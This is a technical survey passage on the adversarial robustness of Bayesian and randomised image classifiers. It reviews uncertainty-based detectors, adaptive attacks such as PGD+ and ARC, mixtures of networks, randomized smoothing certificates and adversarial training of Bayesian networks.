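Gal and Smith also attacked HMC directly, on synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They used a multi-step gradient attack with momentum and compared it with random noise of the same size:

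| Network | Budget | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger budget, the ordinary network's predictions were nearly always wrong but had almost full confidence, while the HMC network's uncertainty increased with the perturbation. The theory predicts this, but the attack used one new draw for each gradient, which is a weak way to attack a distribution, and it was not designed to lower the uncertainty. The HMC network was also fragile to plain noise, which changed 23% of its answers.

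### The early detectors

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) reported that they could distinguish adversarial images from test images using the uncertainty of dropout networks. They presented this as a demonstration of their uncertainty estimates and wrote that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues made detection the main aim. They ran each MNIST image through a small convolutional network 50 times with dropout on and measured the variance of the outputs. The variances for adversarial images had a clearly different distribution from those for clean images and those for images with random noise of the same size. The difference from the noisy images suggests that the detector responds to more than the amount of change.

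*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested four Bayesian methods with several measures of uncertainty. According to Feng and colleagues, it reported good detection but used only one attack, FGSM, and one dataset, MNIST.

Tests with FGSM overstate how well this kind of detector works. FGSM's single step often ends just past the decision boundary, where some of the sampled networks misclassify the image and others do not. An attack with more steps can move the image further, to where the networks agree again.

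### What the dropout detector cost an attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, including the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. They computed its score from $L = 30$ passes with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_L$:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \|p_i\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i\Big\|^2$$

The score is the variance of the class probabilities across draws, summed over the classes. The detector rejects an image if the score exceeds 0.02. If two draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, the score is 0.32, so the detector catches an attack that fools only one of them. If the attack fools both draws and each assigns 0.05 to the correct class, the score is 0 and the detector misses it.

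On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of images from FGSM and another simple attack while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner then tried their own stronger attack, at first without adapting it to the detector. The detector caught 75% of the resulting images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

The first attempt to adapt the attack combined the classifier and the detector in one loss, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs. The uncertainty score is computed from probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so the attack could not balance it against the other terms in the loss. Had the evaluation ended there, the defence would have seemed fairly good.

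In the second attempt, Carlini and Wagner sampled several networks with different dropout patterns and looked for one perturbation that made all of them choose the same wrong class. If enough sampled networks agree, new ones will probably agree too, so the variance falls even though the loss has no uncertainty term. The loss for each network stops falling once the wrong class leads by a set margin, so the attack then concentrates on the networks that have not reached that margin. It succeeded on 98% of images.

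The detector still made the attacker's task harder. Carlini and Wagner measured the straight-line distance between the original and the attacked image, averaged over images:

| Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector | Visible to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | Nearly |
| CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 | No |

The perturbation had to be 1.8 times as large on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. They argue that the perturbation must be larger because it has to work on dropout patterns the attacker has never seen, which requires about as strong a perturbation as transferring to an unseen network. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, provided that someone could find a way to stop perturbations from transferring.

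These distances also help explain why the benefit disappears in later tests. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every MNIST pixel by the usual budget of 0.3 moves the image a distance of up to 8.4. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 allows a distance of up to 1.7. Both limits exceed the average distance needed to beat the dropout detector. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of budget permit different perturbations, but it suggests that the usual budgets are larger than an attacker needs.

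### Later tests, and the cats and dogs

Two studies from 2018 examined methods other than dropout. Feng and colleagues report that Bekasov and Murray tested a sampling method and variational inference, but only on simplified synthetic data. Feng and colleagues credit Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues with the first successful attack on Bayesian detection. That group attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. Gal and Smith had Gaussian processes in mind when they required uncertainty to increase with distance from the data, so the attack weakens the hope that better inference alone would fix the detectors.

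Smith and Gal, who also proved the theorem, reported the most ambitious positive result in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018). They acknowledged the gaps in dropout uncertainty but argued that mutual information in particular could help detect attacks. Their main test used a ResNet-50 with dropout, trained to tell cats from dogs, and compared clean, noisy and adversarial photographs.

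Feng and colleagues examined the code and found a double softmax and normalisation layers left in training mode. The code also made the noisy images incorrectly. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1 after adding noise, which erased most of each picture and made the noisy images look nearly alike. The network had very low uncertainty on them, so the detector accepted them. Accepting noisy images counted as correct, which raised the detector's score even though it was rejecting clean photographs along with the adversarial ones.

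After Feng and colleagues corrected the faults, the detector did no better than random rejection, even against the original ten-step attack. Mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. Against a 40-step attack, the detector rejected more clean photographs than adversarial ones.

Gal and Smith's theory paper includes a related experiment on images of cats and dogs, using a different network. They scored the detector by the chance that an adversarial image gets a higher uncertainty than another image, so random guessing would score 0.5. One dropout network scored 0.63 and an ensemble of five scored 0.77. The experiment followed the set-up of the ResNet-50 study, so the same faults may have affected it.

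### Attacking the label, then the uncertainty

PGD+ is the two-stage attack that Feng and colleagues designed for a defender who rejects inputs with high total uncertainty. It runs as follows.

1. Record the class that the Bayesian network predicts for the clean image.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD to move the averaged prediction away from that class.
3. From the resulting image, run 40 more steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction.
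4. Throughout, use ten posterior draws at each step and stay within the epsilon-ball around the original image.

The attacker does not need to know the true label. The order of the stages matters, as the two-class case makes clear. If $p$ is the averaged probability of the true label, the entropy changes with $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when it is above, so lowering the entropy pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. At $p = 0.7$, that would make the network more certain of the right answer, but once the first stage has moved the image across the boundary to $p = 0.3$, it makes the network more certain of the wrong one.

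Feng and colleagues found that PGD+ was stronger than both an 80-step attack on the label alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the label and uncertainty objectives.

### The selective-accuracy scale

The defender's score is its average selective accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half attacked. This is the average of 100 accuracies, each computed on the images that remain after rejecting the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%.

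Suppose half the images are attacked, and the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly. Its accuracy is 50% when no images are rejected, and rejecting images at random leaves it at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, raising accuracy to 100% once half the images are rejected. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, lowering accuracy to 0%. Feng and colleagues treat the rise and fall as linear and give the best and worst possible scores as 87.5% and 12.5%.

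The exact ends are slightly closer together. When a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, the remaining accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$, which is a curve. Averaging it gives

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\, dr + 0.5 = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 0.847$$

By the same calculation, the worst detector scores about 15.3%. This matters because some of the measured scores sit almost exactly there.

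### The results

The table gives the average selective accuracy in per cent, with the same network designs and budgets as in the accuracy tests.

| Inference | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, Gaussian per weight | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
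| Variational, function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

FGSM again makes detection look easy. Some of the FGSM scores exceed 84.7% because the networks still classify some of the attacked images correctly, whereas the scale is based on the assumption that they misclassify all of them.

Plain PGD brings the three methods that need less computation well below 50% on MNIST, although it attacks only the label. Once the answer is wrong, PGD can keep raising the loss only by making the network more certain of the wrong class, which also lowers the uncertainty. PGD+ brings function-space variational inference down to 17.5%, so a defender using that method rejects nearly all the clean images before the attacked ones and would do much better by rejecting images at random.

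Feng and colleagues write that all methods fail and come close to the minimum, but HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST, which is above chance. HMC's uncertainty was still somewhat higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The researchers partly acknowledge this in their discussion, noting that the approximate methods were less robust than HMC when the evaluation covered uncertainty as well as accuracy.

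Under PGD+ on MNIST, the average loss on the images that the defender did not reject was 4.45 for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the other three methods. The attacker made the HMC network wrong on nearly every image, but the network was much less certain of its wrong answers than those trained with the other methods.

This gives some support to Gal and Smith's view that better inference gives better uncertainty, but only on one dataset. The same method scored 41.3% on FashionMNIST, which is worse than random rejection. The second stage of the attack lowered HMC's MNIST score by only three points, compared with 21 for function-space inference. HMC's uncertainty may be harder to reduce, or the attack may have stalled. A longer attack with more draws and several restarts would help show which. For dropout on MNIST, PGD+ did slightly worse than plain PGD, so the 80-step attack is not always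 the strongest.

### Detecting foreign inputs

Researchers use Bayesian networks more often to detect foreign inputs than to detect attacks. A foreign input, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network trained on digits, belongs to none of the network's classes. Any class the network predicts is wrong, so its uncertainty should be high.

Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could prevent this. They mixed ordinary test images with an equal number from another dataset: clothing for the digit networks, digits for the clothing networks, and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. They then perturbed only the foreign half, using PGD to lower the uncertainty. The table gives the average selective accuracy in per cent without an attack, then under PGD:

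| Inference | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 / 47.2 | 77.6 / 45.1 | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 / 20.0 | 77.1 / 21.4 | 77.5 / 15.3 |
| Variational, Gaussian per weight | 83.9 / 18.0 | 75.3 / 16.8 | 79.2 / 15.3 |
| Variational, function-space | 84.1 / 15.5 | 76.8 / 15.2 | 80.5 / 15.2 |

Without an attack, detection on MNIST was close to perfect. Under PGD, all three CIFAR-10 networks got close to the worst possible score, because they were more certain about almost every perturbed house number than about the real photographs of animals and vehicles. HMC again scored better than the rest but fell below chance.

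This attack is easier than fooling a classifier that also rejects inputs, because the attacker doesn't have to move the image away from a correct answer. Any class will do as long as the network is confident of it.

An attacker can also target the rejection of uncertain inputs. Feng and colleagues cite Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), who raised the uncertainty of correctly classified images and lowered that of misclassified ones, on both ordinary and dropout networks. The attack needs the true labels. It doesn't change the network's accuracy, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would not notice it.

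### Why a good detector would be a surprise

Refusing to answer on adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, though it looks much easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computation is ignored, the best defence that can refuse to answer withstands perturbations at most twice as large as the best defence that must always answer.

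Call a detector robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every perturbation up to $\epsilon$, either gives the right answer or rejects. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search within a distance of $\epsilon/2$ of the input for a point that it accepts, and return the label there.
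3. If there is no such point, guess.

This classifier is correct for every perturbation up to $\epsilon/2$. The detector accepts the clean image, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the perturbed one, so there is at least one point for the search in step 2 to find. Any point it finds is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of the clean image, where every point the detector accepts has the correct label. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

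Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within $\epsilon/2$. This detector may reject more clean images, because its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr uses the result to check published claims about 14 detectors. He worked out the robust classifier that each detector's figures implied and compared it with the best adversarially trained classifier. In 12 cases the implied classifier was far better than the best known one. For example, one detector's reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The gap was smaller for the detector from Feinman and colleagues, with an implied 43% compared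 with 36%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to avoid detection.

The partial benefit that Carlini and Wagner measured passes this check. If the dropout detector withstood attacks at a distance of 1.1 on about half of the CIFAR-10 images, the implied classifier would be right on about half of them at 0.55. That would not be suspicious, because the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison is right on 66% even at the larger distance of 0.85.

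Even if the reduction is right, a fast and robust detector could exist without a fast and robust classifier. The classifier that the reduction builds has to search a whole ball of images for one that the detector accepts, and nobody can do that reliably for a neural network. Tramèr doubts that this possibility helps in practice, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does, but he says the question is open.

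The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. The size of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like region that the attacker fills freely, does not meet this requirement. The definition of robustness covers only perturbed versions of images from the network's own classes, so the theorem does not apply to inputs from outside those classes, for which people most often want a Bayesian network's uncertainty.

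## Answering with a randomly drawn network

Answering each query with a randomly drawn network takes only one forward pass, however many networks the distribution covers, and a perturbation that fools only some of the networks succeeds only some of the time. This helps when the networks share no weakness, but testing with a widely used attack overstates the benefit, and an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly can remove most of it.

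### A game with two networks

The defender and the attacker play a zero-sum game, in which every gain for one is a loss for the other. The defender chooses the probability of drawing each network. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which network is drawn.

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane. Network A gives the point $(x_1, x_2)$ a score of $x_1 + x_2$, network B gives it $x_1 - x_2$, and a positive score means class one. The point $(0.6, 0)$ belongs to class one, and the attacker may move it by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. Moving it that far diagonally down and to the left lowers A's score from 0.6 to −0.11 but leaves B's score at 0.6. Moving it diagonally up and to the left instead fools B but not A. Fooling both would require a negative $x_1$, which the attacker cannot reach.

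| Perturbation | Defender always uses A | Defender always uses B | Defender draws A or B equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at A | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds half the time |
| Aimed at B | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds half the time |

A defender who always uses the same network loses every time, because a white-box attacker knows which one it is. Drawing each of two networks half the time halves the attacker's success. Any other split helps the attacker, who can target the one drawn more often.

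Averaging works even better here. The average score is $x_1$, which stays at 0.1 or above, so the averaging defender is never wrong. Averaging doesn't work this well in general. In the earlier example, the sum of the two classifiers was always wrong.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that no deterministic classifier is optimal against every attack, provided that the attacker incurs a small penalty for each point moved or for the distance moved. An attacker penalised per point moves only those close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This leaves a strip beside the boundary that contains only points of the wrong class, so the defender's best response is to reverse the classifier's answers in that strip. The attacker then changes the attack, and the two never reach an equilibrium.

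Pinot and colleagues show that the game can have a stable outcome when the attacker faces no penalty. For example, if the two classes form bell curves on a line, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

The second theorem shows that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier, again if the attacker incurs a penalty for attacking. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the defender uses the original classifier 95% of the time and the best reply to its attack 5% of the time. An attack that fools only the original now scores $0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$ instead of 0.9. An attack that fools only the reply gains 0.05, which is less than the penalty. The usual measure of robust accuracy includes no such penalty, so the theorem does not guarantee that a mixture will raise it. The theorem also assumes an attacker who does not randomise, but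 this does not weaken the result, because no random choice among perturbations can beat the best one against a known mixture.

Without a penalty, and with two classes, for any mixture there is a deterministic classifier that does at least as well under attack. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the mixture answers "class one". For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "class one" whenever $q(x) > t$. If the worst perturbation of a class-one image lowers $q$ to $q_{\min}$, the mixture is wrong with probability $1 - q_{\min}$. The deterministic classifier is wrong if $t \ge q_{\min}$, which holds for a share $1 - q_{\min}$ of all thresholds. The same reasoning works for the other class, so the deterministic classifier's error under attack, averaged over thresholds, equals the mixture's error. At least one threshold must therefore give an error no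 higher than the mixture's.

A mixture can therefore outperform every network the defender has trained, but it can't outperform every classifier that could be built from them. Its remaining advantage is speed, because it runs only the network it draws, while computing $q(x)$ requires running many.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a recipe for removing the randomness. The defender draws $t$ networks once, keeps them, and answers every query by majority vote. Let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of perturbed images the attacker can choose from, $\delta$ a small probability of failure, and $\eta$ a safety margin. With

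$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

networks, the vote's error under attack is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than $\delta$ plus the share of images on which the best attack fools at least $\tfrac12 - \eta$ of fresh draws. An image on which the attack fools 30% of draws therefore becomes safe, and one on which it fools 60% gets no guarantee. If the random-draw defender is wrong 20% of the time on average and $\eta$ is 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the vote's error could be as high as 50% plus $\delta$.

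The theorem's number of networks is far too large to use in practice. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, and the formula gives about 87 million networks for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Ahmadi and colleagues used eleven adversarially trained networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters. The vote over these networks scored 63.0% under PGD, and a vote over 30 fresh sets of filters scored 62.5%. Both defences scored higher under AutoAttack (67.0% and 65.9%), which ought to be the stronger attack, so the true figures are probably lower.

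### An attack that maximises the wrong quantity

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained one network, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. The defender used the first network 80% of the time. With an attack budget of 8/255, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

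They did adapt their attack to the mixture. At each step, PGD followed the gradient of the expected loss, which they could compute exactly because there were only two networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that this attack can miss perturbations that work. The two networks in the plane illustrate the problem:

| Move | A's score | B's score | Average loss | Queries fooled |
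|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 straight towards lower $x_1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.644 | None |
| 0.5 diagonally, aimed at A | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.593 | Half |

The straight move has the higher average loss, so PGD chooses it, and the experimenter reports a perfectly robust defence. In effect, PGD attacks a third classifier, halfway between A and B, that the defender never uses. The paper calls an attack "inconsistent" if it can fail to find an adversarial perturbation when one exists and every network classifies the original image correctly. More computation does not fix this. With ten random restarts, the measured accuracy of one mixture rose from 61.1% to 63.0%, because a higher average loss can mean fewer fooled networks.

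Their own attack, ARC, works on the networks one at a time:

1. Order the networks from most to least probable.
2. Treat the next network as linear near the current image, and find the shortest route to its decision boundary.
3. Add that direction to the perturbation found so far, with enough weight to fool this network if it is within reach, and rescale the result to the permitted size.
4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the defender's expected accuracy.
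5. Continue through the remaining networks, then repeat the whole pass from the new image until the steps run out.

The researchers prove that ARC is consistent for linear two-class networks, although it may not find the best perturbation. For deep networks the evidence is experimental. They rebuilt the mixture of Pinot and colleagues on four datasets, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere:

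| Dataset | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, expected-loss PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Mixing appeared to add 11 to 15 percentage points, but under ARC the mixture did worse than the single network on every dataset. The single network faced only PGD in this table, which may make it look slightly better than it is. However, when the researchers varied the probabilities and used ARC throughout, using the robust network alone was always best.

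They also drew at random from three CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the perturbations made against the others. If no perturbation could fool two of the three at once, the random-draw defender would have kept at least two-thirds of its accuracy. Expected-loss PGD left 43.4%, and ARC left 14.9%. The attacker could therefore find perturbations that fooled most of the networks at once, so low transfer between pairs of networks is weak evidence that they have no shared weakness.

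ARC needs a finite list of networks, but a Gaussian posterior has infinitely many. An attacker could run ARC on a sample of networks from the posterior and test the resulting attack on newly drawn ones, as in the adapted PGD attack on an average.

### How much a mixture can gain

For two networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag work out exactly when mixing helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the networks' error rates under attack, and let $s$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but has no perturbation that fools both. Mixing beats the better network exactly when $s > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. The best mixture then uses each network half the time, and its error is

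$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - s)$$

In the plane example, all three quantities are 1 and the error is one half. If both networks have an error of 50% and $s$ is 20%, mixing lowers the error to 40%.

The formula also explains why the mixture of Pinot and colleagues failed. In the CIFAR-10 version above, the robust network's error was 54% and the other network's was 100%, so $s$ would have to exceed 46% for mixing to help. That would require separate weaknesses on nearly all the images where the robust network fails. The earlier evaluation had reported an optimum at 90:10, which was a sign of a faulty attack, because a unique optimum for a mixture of two networks must be either 50:50 or a single network.

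With more networks, sorted from the lowest error to the highest, the mixture's error is at least the smallest value of $\eta_k / k$. Five networks with an error of 58% each could in principle bring the error down to 11.6%. Practice falls far short of this. Dbouk and Shanbhag train mixtures with a method called BARRE. It starts with an adversarially trained network, copies it, and trains the copy on adversarial examples against the whole mixture, including the copy. It repeats this for each new network and adjusts the probabilities along the way. On CIFAR-10, with ARC as the attack and small ResNet-20 networks, the results were:

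| Defender | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0% |
| Random draw from five, trained independently | 45.8% |
| Random draw from five, trained with BARRE | 47.4% |

Most of the gain came from drawing at random among independent networks. With four larger ResNet-18 networks, BARRE reached 52.1% robustness, about the same as an ensemble that ran all four on every query, while using a quarter of the compute.

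All these networks had adversarial training. For ordinarily trained networks, $s$ is probably much smaller, since Gubri and colleagues could fool an unseen one on nearly every photograph.

### When the attacker can try again

Robust accuracy counts one attempt per image. If the defender draws a new network for every query, an attacker who fails can submit the same image again. With a success rate of $p$ per independent try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^n$:

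| Success per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Here $p$ is the success rate on a single image. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean that the attacker always succeeds on half the images and never on the rest, in which case retries achieve nothing. It could also mean that the attacker succeeds half the time on every image, in which case a few retries defeat the defence almost completely. Mixing helps only by making some attacks succeed part of the time, and retries remove that benefit.

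They can even leave the defender worse off than with either network alone. Take two networks that each have an error of 50% under attack:

| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Error, one try | Error, many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool both with one perturbation | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Fool either, but only separately | 20% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Fool A only | 10% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
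| Fool B only | 10% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Fool neither | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| All images | 100% | 40% | Nearly 60% |

An attacker who can try enough times needs only one vulnerable network that has a reasonable chance of being drawn. If the posterior yields thousands of distinct networks, any of them could be the vulnerable one.

A website can limit the damage by blocking users after three rejected uploads, but an attacker with unlimited free queries faces almost no obstacle. The defender could reuse the same draw whenever an image comes back, but the attacker could then change one pixel slightly to get a new draw. A defender who averages over enough draws avoids this problem, because the same image gets the same answer every time. Ahmadi and colleagues also point out that important decisions call for consistent answers, even when nobody is attacking.

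### Noise on the input and noise on the weights

Randomized smoothing uses one fixed network $f$ and adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of the weights. The defender runs many noisy copies of the image through the network and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This defence comes with a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give the bound from which a simple certificate follows. For any perturbation $\delta$ and any class $c$,

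$$\big|P(f(x+n)=c) - P(f(x+\delta+n)=c)\big| \;\le\; 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The right-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities that two Gaussians, one centred on $x$ and the other on $x + \delta$, can give to the same set of images. The images that $f$ labels $c$ form one such set, so the bound holds whatever $f$ is.

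Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network answers "dog" on 90% of noisy copies. If the attacker moves the image by 0.25, the right-hand side is about 0.20, so at least 70% of noisy copies still get the answer "dog". "Dog" remains the majority answer for any move of up to 0.52. The tightest version of the bound, which uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, extends this to 0.64. In practice the defender has to estimate the 90% from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

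The guarantee also holds without averaging. If a defender answers from a single noisy copy, a change of 0.25 to the input can raise the error rate by at most 20 percentage points. Pinot and colleagues report CIFAR-10 networks with over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of up to 0.5.

The same argument fails for noise on the weights. The attack doesn't change the distribution of the weights, but the network receives $x$ or $x + \delta$ without added noise, so the set of weights that produce a given answer can change completely. For example, suppose the score is $1000(x - 0.5) + w$, where $w$ is a standard normal weight. A typical draw gives a score close to 10 at $x = 0.51$ and close to −10 at $x = 0.49$, so a change of 0.02 reverses the sign of the score for nearly every draw. Adding input noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ would limit the effect of the same change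 on the probability of any answer to 1.6 percentage points.

A guarantee for random weights, unlike one from randomized smoothing, needs information about how the networks respond to the input. The exception is when weight noise has the same effect as input noise. If the first layer computes $Wx + b$, adding noise $n$ to the image $x$ is the same as adding $Wn$ to the bias $b$, so adding $Wn$ to the bias gives the same certificate as smoothing with $n$.

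### Noise inside the network

Some defences add noise to the activity of a hidden layer. This noise can hide a perturbation only if the perturbation changes that layer by a small amount compared with the noise, and ordinary training does not usefully limit that change.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, take the idea from the brain, where responses to the same stimulus vary from one trial to the next. They trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST and recorded how attacks changed the activity of its second layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variation and retrained the later layers on clean images. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.16 under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square, an attack that uses no gradients:

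| Noise in the second layer | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% |
| Equal and independent for every unit | 4% | 59% |
| Independent, with a different size for each unit | 8% | 71% |
| Correlated between units, as under attack | 33% | 75% |

The paper's text gives 55% for correlated noise under AutoPGD at almost the same budget. It also gives 55% at a budget of 0.1, which is probably the correct budget for that figure.

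Preble and colleagues do not seem to have adapted these attacks to the noise. They describe generating them with a standard software package and do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws. They also do not make clear whether they computed the test perturbations on the noisy network or on the original one. If AutoPGD used one noise draw per step, the ranking in the table is hard to interpret, because the noise that varies most in the directions attacks use may also disrupt the attacker's gradient most. Repeating the attack with 10 and then 100 draws per step would show how much of the 33% remains.

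Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the network with correlated noise scored 57% and the adversarially trained network scored 74%, which counts against the method as a defence. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and are mainly interested in whether the structure of noise in the brain could serve a purpose.

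## Adversarial training and certification of Bayesian networks

A defender can also train a Bayesian network on adversarial examples. Such a network usually keeps some accuracy under attack, but so does a single network trained the same way, so the benefit of the Bayesian approach is the difference in accuracy between them. Several papers have reported a large difference. Roland Zimmermann repeated the best-known test with an attack adapted to the distribution over weights, and most of the difference in that test disappeared.

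### The Adv-BNN objective

Liu and colleagues give each weight its own Gaussian, as Blundell and colleagues do, and change one term of the variational objective. Where ordinary variational inference measures how well the draws fit the training images, Adv-BNN measures how well they fit the worst perturbed versions of those images:

$$\min_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big(-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, w)\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

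The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues added it because the full KL penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large network. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Perturb the images with PGD, drawing new weights at every PGD step.
2. Draw new weights again and compute the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Add the KL term and backpropagate to the mean and standard deviation of every weight.

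The maximum in this objective is the highest average loss that one shared perturbation can cause across the draws. By the inequalities given earlier, a defender who averages predictions never has a higher loss under attack than this maximum, so lowering it also protects that defender. The guarantee covers only the training images, and PGD only approximates the maximum.

For one weight with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $s_0$, the KL term is

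$$\ln\frac{s_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The $\mu^2$ term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, and the logarithm keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking to zero. If we fixed every $\sigma$ at a tiny value, the objective would become ordinary adversarial training with a weight penalty. A fair baseline for Adv-BNN is therefore a single network with a well-chosen weight penalty.

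Liu and colleagues had a reason to expect the noise to help. For a small budget, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$L(w, x, y) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\|_1$$

so adversarial training in effect penalises a steep loss around the training images. On CIFAR-10 the loss remains steep around test images, and Liu and colleagues hoped that random weights would flatten it there too.

### The reported gain

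They attacked with PGD, using one new draw per step. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of ImageNet with small images. The main claim, a 14-point gain, comes from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.035.

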